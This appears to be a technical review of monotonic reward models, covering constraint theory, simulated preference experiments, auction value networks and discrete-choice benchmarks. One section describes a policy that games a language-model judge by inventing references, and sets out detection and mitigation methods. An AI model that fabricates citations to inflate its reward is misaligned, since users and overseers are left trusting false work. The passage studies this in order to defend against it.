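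(1/2σ²) Σ βₖ² + ½ Σ sₐᵦ(θₐ − θᵦ)² + Σ [Φ(θₐ − θᵦ) − c(θₐ − θᵦ)].

The first sum penalises large weights. The second pulls together the scores of each pair of outcomes that the builder has rated as similar, with sₐᵦ as the strength of the pull. The third is the loss on the comparisons, where Φ is a convex function that depends on the distribution of people's answers when two outcomes are equally good. The word "diffusion" comes from an analogy with heat, in which scores spread between similar outcomes and each comparison acts as a heat pump.

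Whether winners always rise depends on the embeddings. With only two outcomes, the condition is

xₐ·xᵦ ≤ min(‖xₐ‖², ‖xᵦ‖²).

P and Q fail it, since 0.39 is more than 0.25. For any number of outcomes, Fageot and colleagues give a sufficient condition:

1. Make a table of the inner products xₐ·xᵦ for all pairs of outcomes.
2. Add a positive number λ to every diagonal entry and invert the resulting matrix.
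3. Check that the inverse has no positive entries off the diagonal, and that each diagonal entry is larger than the absolute values of the other entries in its row added together.

If this holds for every positive λ, the embedding is a diffusion embedding, and a win can never lower the winner's score. A single set of categories meets this condition. For example, if the outcomes are YouTube videos, the model can add a score for the channel to a separate score for the video. A win for one video then raises the scores of the channel's other videos. Combining two sets of categories, such as channel and topic, can break the guarantee even if each set meets the condition on its own.

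Numerical attributes are a much worse fit. With a single feature and no similarity term, the guarantee requires the feature to take at most one positive value, one negative value and zero. Accuracy marks of 5, 7 and 8 violate this because they are three different positive values. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold for the kind of attributes that make a model monotone in its inputs.

Giving every outcome its own additional term helps. A term of scale s adds s² to the outcome's squared length and doesn't change its inner products with other outcomes. P and Q then meet the two-outcome condition once s² reaches 0.14. Fageot and colleagues prove that, for given similarities, any embedding becomes safe if these terms are large enough compared with the features. In simulations with up to 15 outcomes and 15 random features, safe embeddings were much rarer with many outcomes and few features, and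 adding the terms made them noticeably more common.

But individual terms can break dominance. Suppose the score is a positively weighted sum of the attributes plus an individual term. C's win raises its term, while D's stays at zero because no one has compared D with anything. If the second attribute has little or no weight, C scores above D. A builder who needs dominance to hold for unseen outcomes should leave out the individual terms and accept that some winners will drop relative to other outcomes.

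Fageot and colleagues tested accuracy on simulated data. In one test, they drew 500 comparisons among 25 outcomes and repeated the simulation 100 times. A model with both features and individual terms had a lower error than a model with only one of the two. Individual terms alone worked well when there were few features, and features alone worked well when there were many. In the other test, with 20 outcomes in 10 categories and 1,000 repetitions, adding the categories greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed to reach a given error. They plot the errors as curves and don't give a number for the size of the gain. The simulated people followed the same kind of model that the test fitted, which is the most favourable case. The results support using known structure when data are scarce, but they don't isolate the benefit of monotone responses.

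### Running the response test

To test a network ensemble, the builder can set aside some comparisons, then add them back one at a time, retraining after each. Each network should restart from its own initial weights every time, so that random variation doesn't hide the effect of the added comparison. Before and after each retraining, the builder records how far the preferred outcome's score exceeds that of the rejected one and those of a fixed set of other outcomes.

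If the preferred outcome's lead over the rejected outcome shrinks, that is a clear failure, which longer training or a different optimiser may fix. A smaller lead over other outcomes needs a closer look at what the comparison implies about each attribute, as with P and R. No change is normal under a hinge loss if the preferred outcome already led by the full margin.

Graded answers need a different standard. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), which combines comparisons with ratings of single outcomes, proves that a new comparison leaves the score gap unchanged only if it equals the value the model predicted. A preference stronger than predicted widens the gap, and a weaker one narrows it. For example, if Φ spreads answers evenly from −1 to 1 when two outcomes are equally good, the model predicts an answer of about 0.54 for a gap of 2, so an answer of 0.3 correctly narrows the gap even though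 it favours the leading outcome.

### Gaming the attribute scores

A monotone reward model can pass all of these tests and still reward bad outcomes, because it only receives measurements of the attributes. Suppose a language model acts as judge and marks answers for accuracy and clarity, and a policy learns that the judge is impressed by references, including invented ones:

| Answer | True accuracy | Accuracy mark | Clarity mark |
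|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Draft after more research | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Draft with invented references | 5 | 9 | 7 |

Neither of the other answers beats the one with invented references on either mark, so every monotone reward model must score it at least as high as them. Adding the two marks, for example, gives totals of 13, 15 and 16, with the invented references in the top answer. Training on more human comparisons can't move another answer above it, because no weights the constraint permits would produce that ranking.

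An unconstrained network could learn from comparisons that people often dislike answers with very high accuracy marks, such as 9. It would then penalise honest answers with those marks too, because it can't distinguish them from fakes. That may still be the better policy if most answers with such marks are fakes. The monotonicity constraint prevents the network from learning this penalty, and this is the constraint's main drawback when an optimiser can manipulate the measurements.

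To detect gaming, the builder can run the optimiser in stages, for example choosing the best of 4, 16 and then 64 answers. At each stage, people compare the chosen answers with ordinary ones, and someone checks a sample for accuracy by hand. Gaming shows up as a rising reward and accuracy mark while hand-checked accuracy stalls or falls. A small sample will detect only large effects. With 100 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

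If hand checks show that accuracy marks are reliable only up to 8, the builder can cap the mark by replacing a with min(a, 8). The reward stays monotone, and the invented references now tie with the research at 15. The cap limits how much the policy can gain by cheating, but it doesn't remove the incentive, because the draft still gains two points from invented references, which are probably easier to produce than research. The cap also deliberately makes the reward flat in a above 8, so real improvements in accuracy beyond that point earn nothing more.

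Diminishing returns can be added by replacing the accuracy mark with its square root. This shrinks the gain from invented references from 3 to 0.55, but it also shrinks the gain from research from 2 to 0.38. The answer with invented references still scores higher, because no increasing function of the mark can change the order of two answers that differ only in that mark. Diminishing returns help when cheating makes something else worse. Suppose invented references raise the accuracy mark from 7 to 10 but clutter the text, so that clarity falls from 6 to 4. The sum of the marks rises from 13 to 14, but the sum of their logarithms falls, because it ranks answers in the same order as their product, which drops from 42 to 40.

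**Uncertainty penalties.** Subtracting a multiple of an ensemble's standard deviation from its average score discourages the search from moving far beyond the outcomes people have judged, but the result may not be monotone even if every network is. Suppose that, above the best outcome compared so far, one network adds 1 point per accuracy mark and another adds 5. The average then rises by 3 per mark and the standard deviation by 2, so subtracting two standard deviations makes the score fall by 1 per mark. Using the ensemble's lowest score instead, which rises by 1 per mark in this example, preserves monotonicity because the minimum of non-decreasing functions is also non-decreasing.

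Neither version solves the problem in the table if honest answers with marks of 9 are common in the training data. The networks all receive the same inflated 9, and the differences between their outputs reflect different estimates of what people want, not whether the mark is honest.

A more direct remedy is to have a program count the references it cannot find and to add the negative of that count as another constrained attribute. The answer with invented references is then worse on one attribute and no longer dominates the other answers, so the model can learn from human comparisons to rank it last. The policy may also learn to evade the checker, for instance by citing real papers that don't support its claims, so the hand checks need to continue during training.

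## Experiments on learned preferences

The tests above describe how one trained model behaves, but finding out whether the constraint improved it requires training two networks on the same preferences, one with the constraint and one without. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison for MoNNE, and Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone-Value Neural Networks*, ran it for bidders in auctions. Both comparisons used computer-simulated people rather than real ones.

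### How the MoNNE experiments worked

Each simulated decision maker chooses according to a fixed utility formula. The reward model receives only these choices, not the formula. The experimenters know the formula, so they can calculate the regret, which is the best achievable utility minus the utility of the best design measured so far.

Wang and colleagues used six problems. The first four are mathematical test problems, and the last two come from vehicle design.

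| Problem | Design variables | Attributes | Simulated utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ2 | 3 | 2 | Weighted sum |
| VLMOP3 | 2 | 3 | Sum with diminishing returns |
| ZDT1 | 10 | 2 | Sum plus a product of exponentials |
| OSY | 6 | 8 | Sum of squares |
| VehicleSafety | 5 | 3 | Product of three rising curves |
| CarCabDesign | 7 | 9 | Product of the attributes, each plus a constant |

Runs on DTLZ2 and VLMOP3 started with 16 measured outcomes and 10 comparisons, and runs on the four larger problems started with 32 outcomes and 20 comparisons. Every step then added one measured design and one comparison. Each method ran 20 times on each problem, and a run stopped early if its regret fell below 0.00001.

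OSY, VehicleSafety and CarCabDesign are less demanding than they look because a best design is at a corner of the permitted range. Wang and colleagues point out that this type of search tends to explore the edges of the range, so it can do well on these problems even with a mediocre reward model. The sum of squares in OSY is monotone only where no attribute is negative.

The simulated people made mistakes because the program added normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to the difference in utility before each choice. When two outcomes differ by 0.1, a person picks the worse one 16% of the time. When they differ by 0.01, this rises to 46%, which is nearly random. The noise therefore matters most late in a search, when the remaining candidates are almost equally good. The simulated people paired with MoNNE generally made more mistakes than those paired with the main rival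 model, possibly because MoNNE reached these close comparisons sooner.

### Results against other models

The main baseline was a Gaussian process without a monotonicity constraint, the model Lin and colleagues had used for the same task. It treats the unknown utility as a random smooth function and gives every outcome an expected score and an uncertainty. The second baseline was a linear score with positive weights, and the third was a Bayesian version of the monotonic network, trained with variational inference. Wang and colleagues also included methods that do not use preferences during the search and, as an upper limit, one that used the true utility.

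MoNNE had the lowest regret of the methods that had to learn the utility from comparisons of outcomes, followed by the Bayesian monotonic network and then the Gaussian process. The one exception was DTLZ2, where the true utility is a weighted sum and the linear model did slightly better than MoNNE. MoNNE consistently beat the linear model on the other five problems, so monotonicity was not enough without sufficient flexibility. Wang and colleagues show regret only as curves, which give the order of the methods but no exact margins.

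The table shows how well each model predicted choices between random pairs after training on the first 10 or 20 comparisons. It also lists the average probability that each model assigned to the option the person chose.

| Problem | Accuracy: Gaussian process | Accuracy: MoNNE | Accuracy: Bayesian monotonic | Probability: Gaussian process | Probability: MoNNE | Probability: Bayesian monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
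| DTLZ2 | 90% | 92% | 90% | 0.622 | 0.924 | 0.855 |
| VLMOP3 | 86% | 92% | 84% | 0.625 | 0.915 | 0.731 |
| ZDT1 | 92% | 96% | 94% | 0.674 | 0.951 | 0.911 |
| VehicleSafety | 82% | 86% | 86% | 0.630 | 0.863 | 0.848 |
| OSY | 82% | 88% | 88% | 0.640 | 0.878 | 0.886 |
| CarCabDesign | 84% | 96% | 94% | 0.658 | 0.951 | 0.911 |

MoNNE's average accuracy over the six problems is 91.7%, compared with 86.0% for the Gaussian process and 89.3% for the Bayesian monotonic network. The accuracies on individual problems are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each comes from 50 test pairs. If so, MoNNE got 275 of 300 pairs right and the Gaussian process got 258. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real, but the differences on individual problems are mostly one to three pairs. The gap between the two monotonic networks is too small to show which is more accurate.

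Wang and colleagues measure the quality of a model's uncertainty by the average probability it assigns to the chosen option, but this rewards overconfidence. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if it assigns a well-calibrated 70% to its predicted option, but 0.70, exactly its accuracy, if it always assigns 100%. MoNNE's scores are within one percentage point of its accuracy on every problem, so the measure can't show whether its probabilities drop when it is likely to be wrong. The Gaussian process is underconfident, since it is right more than 80% of the time but assigns only about 64% to the chosen option. Wang and colleagues attribute this to scale invariance.

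MoNNE also learned from fewer comparisons than the Gaussian process on the two-peaked utility that Leaky ReLU networks failed to capture. It recovered both peaks with 15 comparisons, while the Gaussian process did so only with 30. These peaks are compatible with monotonicity because they lie along a line on which one attribute falls as the other rises. The Gaussian process trained faster, in under half a second.

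MoNNE also stayed ahead when the noise was zero and when it rose to 0.5. Utility in VehicleSafety only varies by about 0.6, so many choices were close to random at the higher setting. The Gaussian process deteriorated badly there, while MoNNE continued to find reasonable designs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the monotonicity constraint, which still holds when the answers are noisy. An unconstrained model has to learn from those unreliable answers whether each input raises or lowers utility.

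### What the ablation isolates

MoNNE differs from the Gaussian process in several ways, including the type of model, the loss, the treatment of scale, the constraint and the rule for choosing questions. The Gaussian process used EUBO, while MoNNE used the independent variant. To separate the effects of some of these differences, Wang and colleagues removed one component of MoNNE at a time.

Removing the monotonicity constraint raised the regret, and so did replacing the eight networks with one. But the unconstrained ensemble still beat the Gaussian process, so part of MoNNE's advantage over earlier work does not come from monotonicity. The constraint's contribution is the gap between MoNNE and the unconstrained ensemble, which is smaller than the gap between MoNNE and the Gaussian process. The only evidence for this contribution is the regret curves, because the accuracy figures leave out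 the unconstrained ensemble.

Restricting questions to measured outcomes handicapped the Gaussian process. When Wang and colleagues lifted this restriction for that model alone, its regret fell but remained above MoNNE's. They did not test a monotone Gaussian process, which would have been the most informative baseline because it would have shown whether monotonicity helps another type of model as much. They argue that one existing version needs settings that a user would have to know in advance, and that others have no obvious way to learn from comparisons.

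Even the gap between the two ensembles may not be due to monotonicity alone. MoNNE computes each weight as an exponential, which makes the weights positive but also changes how fast they move during training. A cleaner control would keep the exponential and fix the sign of each weight at random, so that the two networks differ only in whether the signs agree with the person's preferences. The Swish activation can also decrease, so positive weights don't guarantee a monotonic network, and the experiment really compares positive weights with unconstrained ones. Wang and colleagues also compared activations and network depths on the same six problems used for the main results, which may make MoNNE look slightly better than it would on new problems. This effect is probably small, since the alternatives performed about equally well.

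### A network for bidders' values

The second set of experiments concerns auctions where people bid on bundles of items, such as licences to use radio frequencies in different regions. A bidder may value two neighbouring licences at more than the sum of their separate values, or may need only one of two similar licences. Eighteen items can form 262,144 possible bundles, and 98 items can form about 3 × 10²⁹. No bidder can report a value for each bundle, so the auctioneer asks for perhaps 100 values and predicts the rest.

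Weissteiner and colleagues assume that adding an item never lowers a bundle's value, because bidders in many auctions can discard items they don't want. The network has one input per item, set to 1 if the item is in the bundle and 0 otherwise, so this assumption means that the bundle's value is monotonic in every input. They also assume that the empty bundle is worth nothing.

Their monotone-value neural network (MVNN) combines three restrictions:

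- All weights are zero or positive.
- All biases are zero or negative.
- Every hidden unit uses a bounded ReLU, min(1, max(0, z)), which is flat below 0 and above 1.

The restrictions on the weights and the activation make the network monotone. The restriction on the biases makes every hidden unit output zero for the empty bundle, so the prediction is zero too. A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't need the restriction on the biases, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change how the scores compare.

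A single unit can represent either kind of relationship between two licences. With weights (1, 1) and a bias of −1, it outputs 0 for one licence and 1 for both, so the licences are valuable only together. With the same weights and a bias of 0, it outputs 1 for either licence or both, so a second licence adds nothing. An ordinary ReLU with the same restrictions could not represent this case, for the convexity reason given earlier.

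Weissteiner and colleagues prove that an MVNN can exactly represent every monotone value function that assigns zero to the empty bundle. Their construction uses two hidden layers with 2^m − 1 units each for m items, which is infeasible for 98 items. But fitting q reported values needs at most q units per layer, and the networks in the experiments had no more than 64 hidden units in total.

### Prediction from few reports

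The bidders came from a simulator that reproduces four kinds of spectrum auction, the largest modelled on a Canadian sale of 4G licences. Each network trained on the true values of a few random bundles and then predicted the values of about 210,000 others, in 30 simulated auctions. Weissteiner and colleagues tuned the settings of the MVNN and an ordinary ReLU network separately, with the same search method and size limits.

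For a reward model, the most relevant result is the Kendall rank correlation. Without ties, it equals the share of pairs that the network puts in the right order minus the share it reverses. A value of 0.8 therefore means that 90% of pairs are in the right order. The results for regional bidders, a type present in all four simulations, are:

| Simulated auction | Reported values | MVNN | Ordinary network | Difference |
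|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergy, 18 items | 10 | 0.633 | 0.557 | 0.076 |
| | 20 | 0.882 | 0.815 | 0.067 |
| | 50 | 0.974 | 0.953 | 0.021 |
| Local synergy, 18 items | 10 | 0.605 | 0.504 | 0.101 |
| | 50 | 0.860 | 0.812 | 0.048 |
| | 100 | 0.918 | 0.857 | 0.061 |
| Single region, 29 items | 10 | 0.562 | 0.544 | 0.018 |
| | 50 | 0.931 | 0.823 | 0.108 |
| | 100 | 0.948 | 0.895 | 0.053 |
| Multiple regions, 98 items | 10 | 0.322 | 0.255 | 0.067 |
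| | 100 | 0.779 | 0.572 | 0.207 |
| | 300 | 0.851 | 0.809 | 0.042 |

The MVNN leads in every row, and in the two larger auctions its lead is largest at the middle amount of data. Ten values are too few for either network to learn much about 98 items, while with 300 the ordinary network can learn the direction of most effects from the data. For two groups of national bidders, the ordinary network ranked bundles slightly better after ten reports (0.710 against 0.693, and 0.414 against 0.365).

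Better predictions of value don't always produce a better ranking. For one type of bidder in the single-region auction, with both networks trained on ten reports, the MVNN had an R² of 0.54 and the ordinary network had −2.12, which is far worse than predicting the average every time. Their rank correlations were nearly equal, at 0.626 and 0.607, so the MVNN would have been only slightly better as a reward model that just ranks outcomes.

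Monotonicity alone determines the ranking of almost none of the test pairs. If each item is in a bundle with probability one half, one of two random bundles contains the other in only about 1% of pairs with 18 items, and in only 0.05% with 29. So the improvement in ranking must come mostly from pairs in which neither bundle contains the other. Excluding functions whose value falls when an item is added leaves fewer functions that fit the reports, and the remaining ones also predict trade-offs better. This is encouraging for reward models, where most of the difficult comparisons involve trade-offs.

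However, the ordinary network differs from the MVNN in its activation as well as its weights, and its structure does not set the empty bundle's value to zero, so the gains can only be attributed to the MVNN design as a whole. Weissteiner and colleagues also chose the settings using the true values of about 52,000 bundles in each of a set of other simulated auctions. Someone with 20 human answers would not have such data.

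### Results in the auction

The experiments then used the networks in complete auctions. Each bidder first reported its values for 40 random bundles. In each later round, the program trained a network for every bidder, searched for the division of items with the highest total predicted value, and asked bidders to value the bundles it had found, up to 100 values each. This search tends to pick bundles whose values the networks overestimate, so it is a harder test than predicting the values of random bundles and is closer to optimising against a reward model.

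The efficiency loss is the percentage of the best possible total value that the final division fails to achieve. The averages over 50 auctions were:

| Simulated auction | MVNN | Ordinary network | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergy | 0% | 0% | 30.3% |
| Local synergy | 0.70% | 2.91% | 31.7% |
| Single region | 0.23% | 1.13% | 28.6% |
| Multiple regions | 8.16% | 9.05% | 48.8% |

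In the local-synergy and single-region auctions, the monotonicity constraint cut the loss by more than three quarters. The simplest auction was too easy to show a difference between the networks. Both networks also lost far less than random questioning, so most of the total gain came from choosing questions with a learned model, with or without the constraint.

The result for the largest auction is mixed. Weissteiner and colleagues ran three versions of each network, with settings tuned for 10, 100 or 300 reports, and their main results use whichever version had the lowest loss in these same 50 auctions. The MVNN's losses were 8.16%, 8.67% and 9.96%, and the ordinary network's were 10.96%, 10.19% and 9.05%, so the ordinary network did better with the settings tuned for 300 reports. In the local-synergy and single-region auctions, the MVNN had lower losses with all three settings.

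Monotonicity also made the search faster. The search finds the best division by solving a mixed-integer program, the kind of optimisation used earlier to certify networks. A bounded ReLU needs two yes-or-no variables and an ordinary ReLU only one, yet the MVNN's programs took less time to solve, especially for larger networks. This may be partly because solvers work faster with tight limits on each unit's output. These limits are easy to find in a monotone network, because each unit's output is lowest for the empty bundle and highest for the bundle of all items. The same method would work for a reward model constrained to be monotone in every input.

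### Simulated and real judges

In both sets of experiments, the simulated people have monotone preferences because the experimenters gave them monotone formulas. The constraint is therefore correct, and only one of the two networks has it, so it would be surprising if it didn't help. The experiments estimate how much a correct constraint helps, but not how often real people violate it or how much harm a wrong constraint does. The accuracy gains that Fageot and colleagues report have the same limitation.

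The simulations also leave out the systematic inconsistencies that real people can show. In the MoNNE experiments, errors are independent of one another and become rare as the difference in utility grows. The simulated bidders report their values truthfully and without error. *Deep neural networks for choice analysis* (2024) cites Lichtenstein and Slovic's finding of preference reversal, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Such people may still always want more money, but no single score can explain both their choices and their prices, with or without a monotonicity constraint.

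An easy extension, which neither set of experiments includes, would be to simulate a person who prefers a middle value of one attribute and still constrain the network to be monotonic in that attribute. This would show how many comparisons an unconstrained network needs before it outperforms the wrongly constrained one.

### Evidence from real choices

A limited search found no study that trained a monotonic reward network on real people's pairwise comparisons. The closest evidence comes from research on how people choose among several options when travelling or shopping. The standard model in this research is the multinomial logit, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to its utility. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The utility is usually a weighted sum of the option's attributes, and researchers can require the weight on cost to be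 negative.

*Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares several models on three datasets. One contains 10,719 answers from Swiss travellers choosing between a train, a car and a proposed line called Swissmetro. Another records 81,086 real trips in London. The third has 6,362 choices by 728 people among wearable devices with different prices, functions and security labels. One of the models is a network with non-negative weights and ReLU activations on the cost inputs. Two others, Mitra and TabPFN, are large unconstrained networks pretrained on synthetic tables.

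| Model | Monotone in cost | Swissmetro | London | Wearables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | Yes | 63.6% | 70.8% | 62.8% |
| Monotonic network | Yes | 63.1% | 52.6% | 64.0% |
| TasteNet | Yes | 70.2% | 72.4% | 63.4% |
| Mitra | No | 77.7% | 74.2% | 67.1% |
| TabPFN | No | 76.2% | Not tested | 67.0% |

The monotonic network did no better than a weighted sum on Swissmetro and much worse in London. Its 1.2-point lead on the wearables is within the sampling error of a test set of about 950 choices. Monotonicity in cost can't explain the poor result in London, because the logit and TasteNet (a network that learns a separate set of signed weights for each kind of person) are monotone in cost too. Non-negative weights and ReLU make the network convex, which may have contributed, or the network may have trained badly. The comparison includes no unconstrained version of the same network,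 so it doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

The unconstrained models predicted real choices best, but part of their lead on Swissmetro arose because the same travellers appear in the training and test data. When Wang, Sun and colleagues tested on new travellers, Mitra's lead over the logit shrank from 14 points to 5. With thousands of choices to learn from, flexibility can improve predictions more than a constraint does, but these results are weak evidence about models trained on 20 comparisons.

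High accuracy did not make the unconstrained models monotone. When the experimenters slightly raised the price of a wearable, TabPFN's predicted chance that a person would choose it fell in only 41% of cases, and Mitra's in 46%. After a 10% price rise for the first device, TabPFN predicted that its share of choices would grow by 4.4 percentage points, while the logit predicted a fall of 4.8. A test on held-out choices would have ranked TabPFN above the logit without revealing this error. *Deep neural networks for choice analysis* also cites a travel experiment in which deep networks predicted demand that did not fall steadily as costs rose. One response is a soft constraint, and *Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Discrete Choice Models* (2023) adds one as a penalty computed on artificial pairs that differ in one feature and need no human label.

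Wang, Sun and colleagues propose a way to keep most of the accuracy. They first fit the logit with its sign constraints and freeze it, then train a small network that adjusts the utilities using Mitra's or TabPFN's predicted probabilities. With Mitra, the combined model was 76.2% accurate on Swissmetro, 72.9% in London and 66.1% on the wearables. The model is monotone in cost only while Mitra's predictions stay fixed. Those predictions depend on cost, so if they are recomputed after a price change, cost also affects the utility through them, without a sign constraint. With recomputed predictions, the model predicted more driving in London after the cost of driving rose in 8 of 10 repetitions. A reward model that combines constrained attributes with a language model's judgement of the same answer could fail in the same way.

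A fairly small experiment could settle whether the monotonicity constraint makes reward models more accurate. Suppose 35 people each made 50 comparisons between outcomes with named attributes. For each person, the experimenters could train the same network with and without the constraint on 20 comparisons and test both versions on the other 30. That gives 1,050 test comparisons, roughly enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 86% to 90%. Including a few dominated pairs in the test set would also measure how often people choose against the constraint.

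## Evidence from ordinary prediction tasks and from theory

Most tests of monotonicity on real data use tasks where a model predicts a number or a yes-or-no outcome, such as fuel consumption or loan default. These tasks involve no comparisons, but they can show whether knowing the direction of an effect makes predictions more accurate.

### Monotonicity hints

In an early example, *Monotonicity Hints*, Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996) trained small networks on two datasets. The first had 666 credit-card applications with six numerical features, and the networks predicted which applicants would default. The second had five blood-test results for each of 345 patients, and the networks predicted how many drinks a patient had per day.

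A hint was a soft constraint. For each feature, Sill and Abu-Mostafa generated 500 pairs of artificial inputs that differed only in that feature. Whenever the prediction moved the wrong way within a pair, they added the square of the movement to the loss, with a heavy weight. The results are averages over 200 random splits into training and test data:

| Method | Credit: wrong predictions | Drinks: squared error |
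|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 23.7 ± 0.2% | 0.873 ± 0.013 |
| Network | 24.6 ± 0.3% | 0.920 ± 0.014 |
| Network with early stopping | 23.4 ± 0.3% | 0.871 ± 0.013 |
| Network with hints | 21.8 ± 0.2% | 0.830 ± 0.013 |

The ordinary network overfitted and did worse than a linear model, and its violations of monotonicity increased as it overfitted. Early stopping, which ends training when errors on held-out data are lowest, only made it perform as well as the linear model. The network trained with hints did better than both. However, early stopping held out 100 of the 550 credit cases, so the network with hints also had more data to learn from. The 200 splits reuse the same 666 applicants, so the ± figures understate the uncertainty about new applicants.

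The credit data came without descriptions of the features, so Sill and Abu-Mostafa fitted a linear model to the training data and used the sign of each weight as the direction of that feature's effect. This worked with 550 cases but would be risky with very few. For example, a linear model fitted to the two comparisons between A, B and C gives the second attribute a negative weight, so a hint based on it would enforce the wrong direction.

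Sill later described the hints as enforcing monotonicity only approximately. His min-max network, published the following year, made the constraint hard.

### Training on 1 to 50 examples

Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2012), in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, tested monotonicity constraints on Bayesian networks, which store a table of probabilities for each variable given the variables that influence it. On five public datasets, they trained the same network with and without the constraints on 1 to 50 examples, and repeated each training-set size 50 times.

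The constrained version was at least as accurate as the unconstrained one at nearly every size. Altendorf and colleagues conclude that constraints help most with fewer than ten examples, although they note that the two versions often tied on very small samples. On fuel consumption, the constrained version became more accurate than the unconstrained one as the number of examples grew, provided the inputs were divided into three or five levels instead of two. The paper reports the results only as curves, so the exact gains are hard to state.

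When the examples contradicted a constraint, the best fit the constraint allowed gave both settings the same probability, much as clipping produced a tie between C and D. Altendorf and colleagues avoided these ties by requiring a minimum gap between the two probabilities. This helped on some small samples, but accuracy improved more slowly with the gap as data accumulated.

On one dataset, Altendorf and colleagues expected survival after breast-cancer surgery to fall with age, but both younger and older patients had a high chance of surviving. Always predicting the more common result did better than the constrained model, even with 50 examples. The unconstrained model also did badly because it had the same mistaken structure, so the constraints were only part of the problem.

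### Benchmarks of monotonic architectures

More recent papers compare monotonic networks on five standard datasets, which cover heart disease, fuel consumption (Auto MPG), reoffending in Florida (COMPAS), the number of comments on blog posts (Blog Feedback), and loan default. Kim and Lee list the dataset sizes, and the scores below are from Sartor and colleagues. The scores are accuracies except for Auto MPG (mean squared error) and Blog Feedback (root mean squared error), where lower is better.

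| Dataset | Rows | Inputs (constrained) | Non-negative weights, sigmoid | Lipschitz design | Kim and Lee | Sartor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart Disease | 303 | 13 (2) | 89 ± 1% | 90 ± 2% | 88 ± 4% | 94 ± 1% |
| Auto MPG | 398 | 7 (3) | 10.31 ± 1.86 | 7.58 ± 1.20 | 7.44 ± 1.20 | 7.34 ± 0.46 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 13 (4) | 69.3 ± 0.1% | 69.3 ± 0.1% | 69.3 ± 0.9% | 69.5 ± 0.1% |
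| Blog Feedback | 54,270 | 276 (8) | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 0.160 ± 0.001 | 0.150 ± 0.001 | 0.149 ± 0.001 |
| Loan Defaulter | 488,909 | 28 (5) | 65.2 ± 0.1% | 65.4 ± 0.1% | 65.0 ± 0.1% | 65.4 ± 0.1% |

The choice of architecture appears to matter more on the small datasets. The best and worst of these four designs differ by six points on Heart Disease and by 29% in squared error on Auto MPG, but by only 0.4 points on Loan Defaulter. Scores on the small datasets are also noisier, since six points on Heart Disease correspond to 18 patients.

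These scores can't show what the constraint contributes, because every network in the table is monotonic. Neither paper tests an unconstrained network on the five datasets or varies the number of training rows. Both include XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, but Sartor and colleagues count it among the methods that guarantee monotonicity.

Differences in implementation can also affect accuracy as much as differences in architecture. For a network with non-negative weights on COMPAS, Kim and Lee report 67.3% accuracy, while Sartor and colleagues report 69.3% for their sigmoid version. That two-point gap is ten times the gap between the best and worst designs on COMPAS in the table.

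### Tests against unconstrained networks

Kim and Lee compared their monotonic network with an unconstrained MLP on artificial data. A third network had the same connections as the monotonic one but used ordinary weights and ReLU activations. The target was a standard function of five inputs, and the monotonic network was constrained in the two inputs with linear effects. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the training targets and measured the squared error against the true function.

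| Standard deviation of noise | Monotonic network | Same connections, unconstrained | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 2.22 | 6.03 | 12.73 |
| 10 | 4.02 | 25.69 | 63.61 |
| 20 | 7.73 | 118.02 | 270.01 |

Without noise, the monotonic network was the least accurate, even though its constraints were correct. With a lot of noise, it was far more accurate than the unconstrained networks. But at the two highest noise levels, both unconstrained networks did worse than always predicting the function's average, which would give an error of about 24. Early stopping or a penalty on large weights would probably have narrowed the gap considerably. The monotonic network's bounded activations may also have limited its overfitting, so the constraint may not explain its whole advantage.

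In another test, Kim and Lee varied how many inputs were constrained to be monotonic. They generated 1,000 rows from a function that rises with each of 20 inputs and added 20 irrelevant inputs. The squared error fell from 12.8 with one constrained input to 6.3 with ten and 1.5 with all 20. This is good evidence that each correct constraint helps, although in their design a constrained input also passes through a different kind of unit.

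Salim and colleagues compared their soft penalty with unpenalised networks on real data, using 67,498 pairs of places in Chicago linked by ride-hailing trips. The penalty lowered the squared error by up to 36%, but they report only the best result from five penalty weights. For one network and one commuting variable, the error was 14.4 with no penalty, 12.3 with a weight of 0.2 and 21.0 with a weight of 0.4. If errors vary this much, the best of five runs will often beat a single unpenalised run by luck. For their convolutional network, the average absolute error rose in all five cases in which the squared error fell.

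### How many pairs the constraint settles

A monotone reward model ranks every dominated pair correctly, or at worst as a tie, without needing a label. If two random outcomes have d independent attributes, each has a (1/2)^d chance of being better on all of them, so one dominates the other with probability 2^(1−d).

With 20 random outcomes, which form 190 pairs, the averages are:

| Attributes | Chance that one outcome dominates the other | Dominated pairs among 190 | Outcomes that no other dominates |
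|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 95 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 11.9 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 0.4 | 19.7 |

The last column matters when the aim is to find the best outcome. The constraint leaves about four of 20 candidates when there are two attributes, but usually eliminates none when there are ten. Attributes that tend to rise together produce more dominated pairs.

The arrangement of the outcomes can matter more than their number. Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1997) show in *Monotonicity* that the capacity of monotone functions with 0 or 1 outputs (roughly, how many arbitrary labels they can fit) depends heavily on how the inputs are distributed. Suppose someone labels 20 outcomes as good or bad. If the outcomes form a chain in which each dominates the next, only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible labellings are monotone. If they all lie on a trade-off line, like A, B and C, every labelling is monotone.

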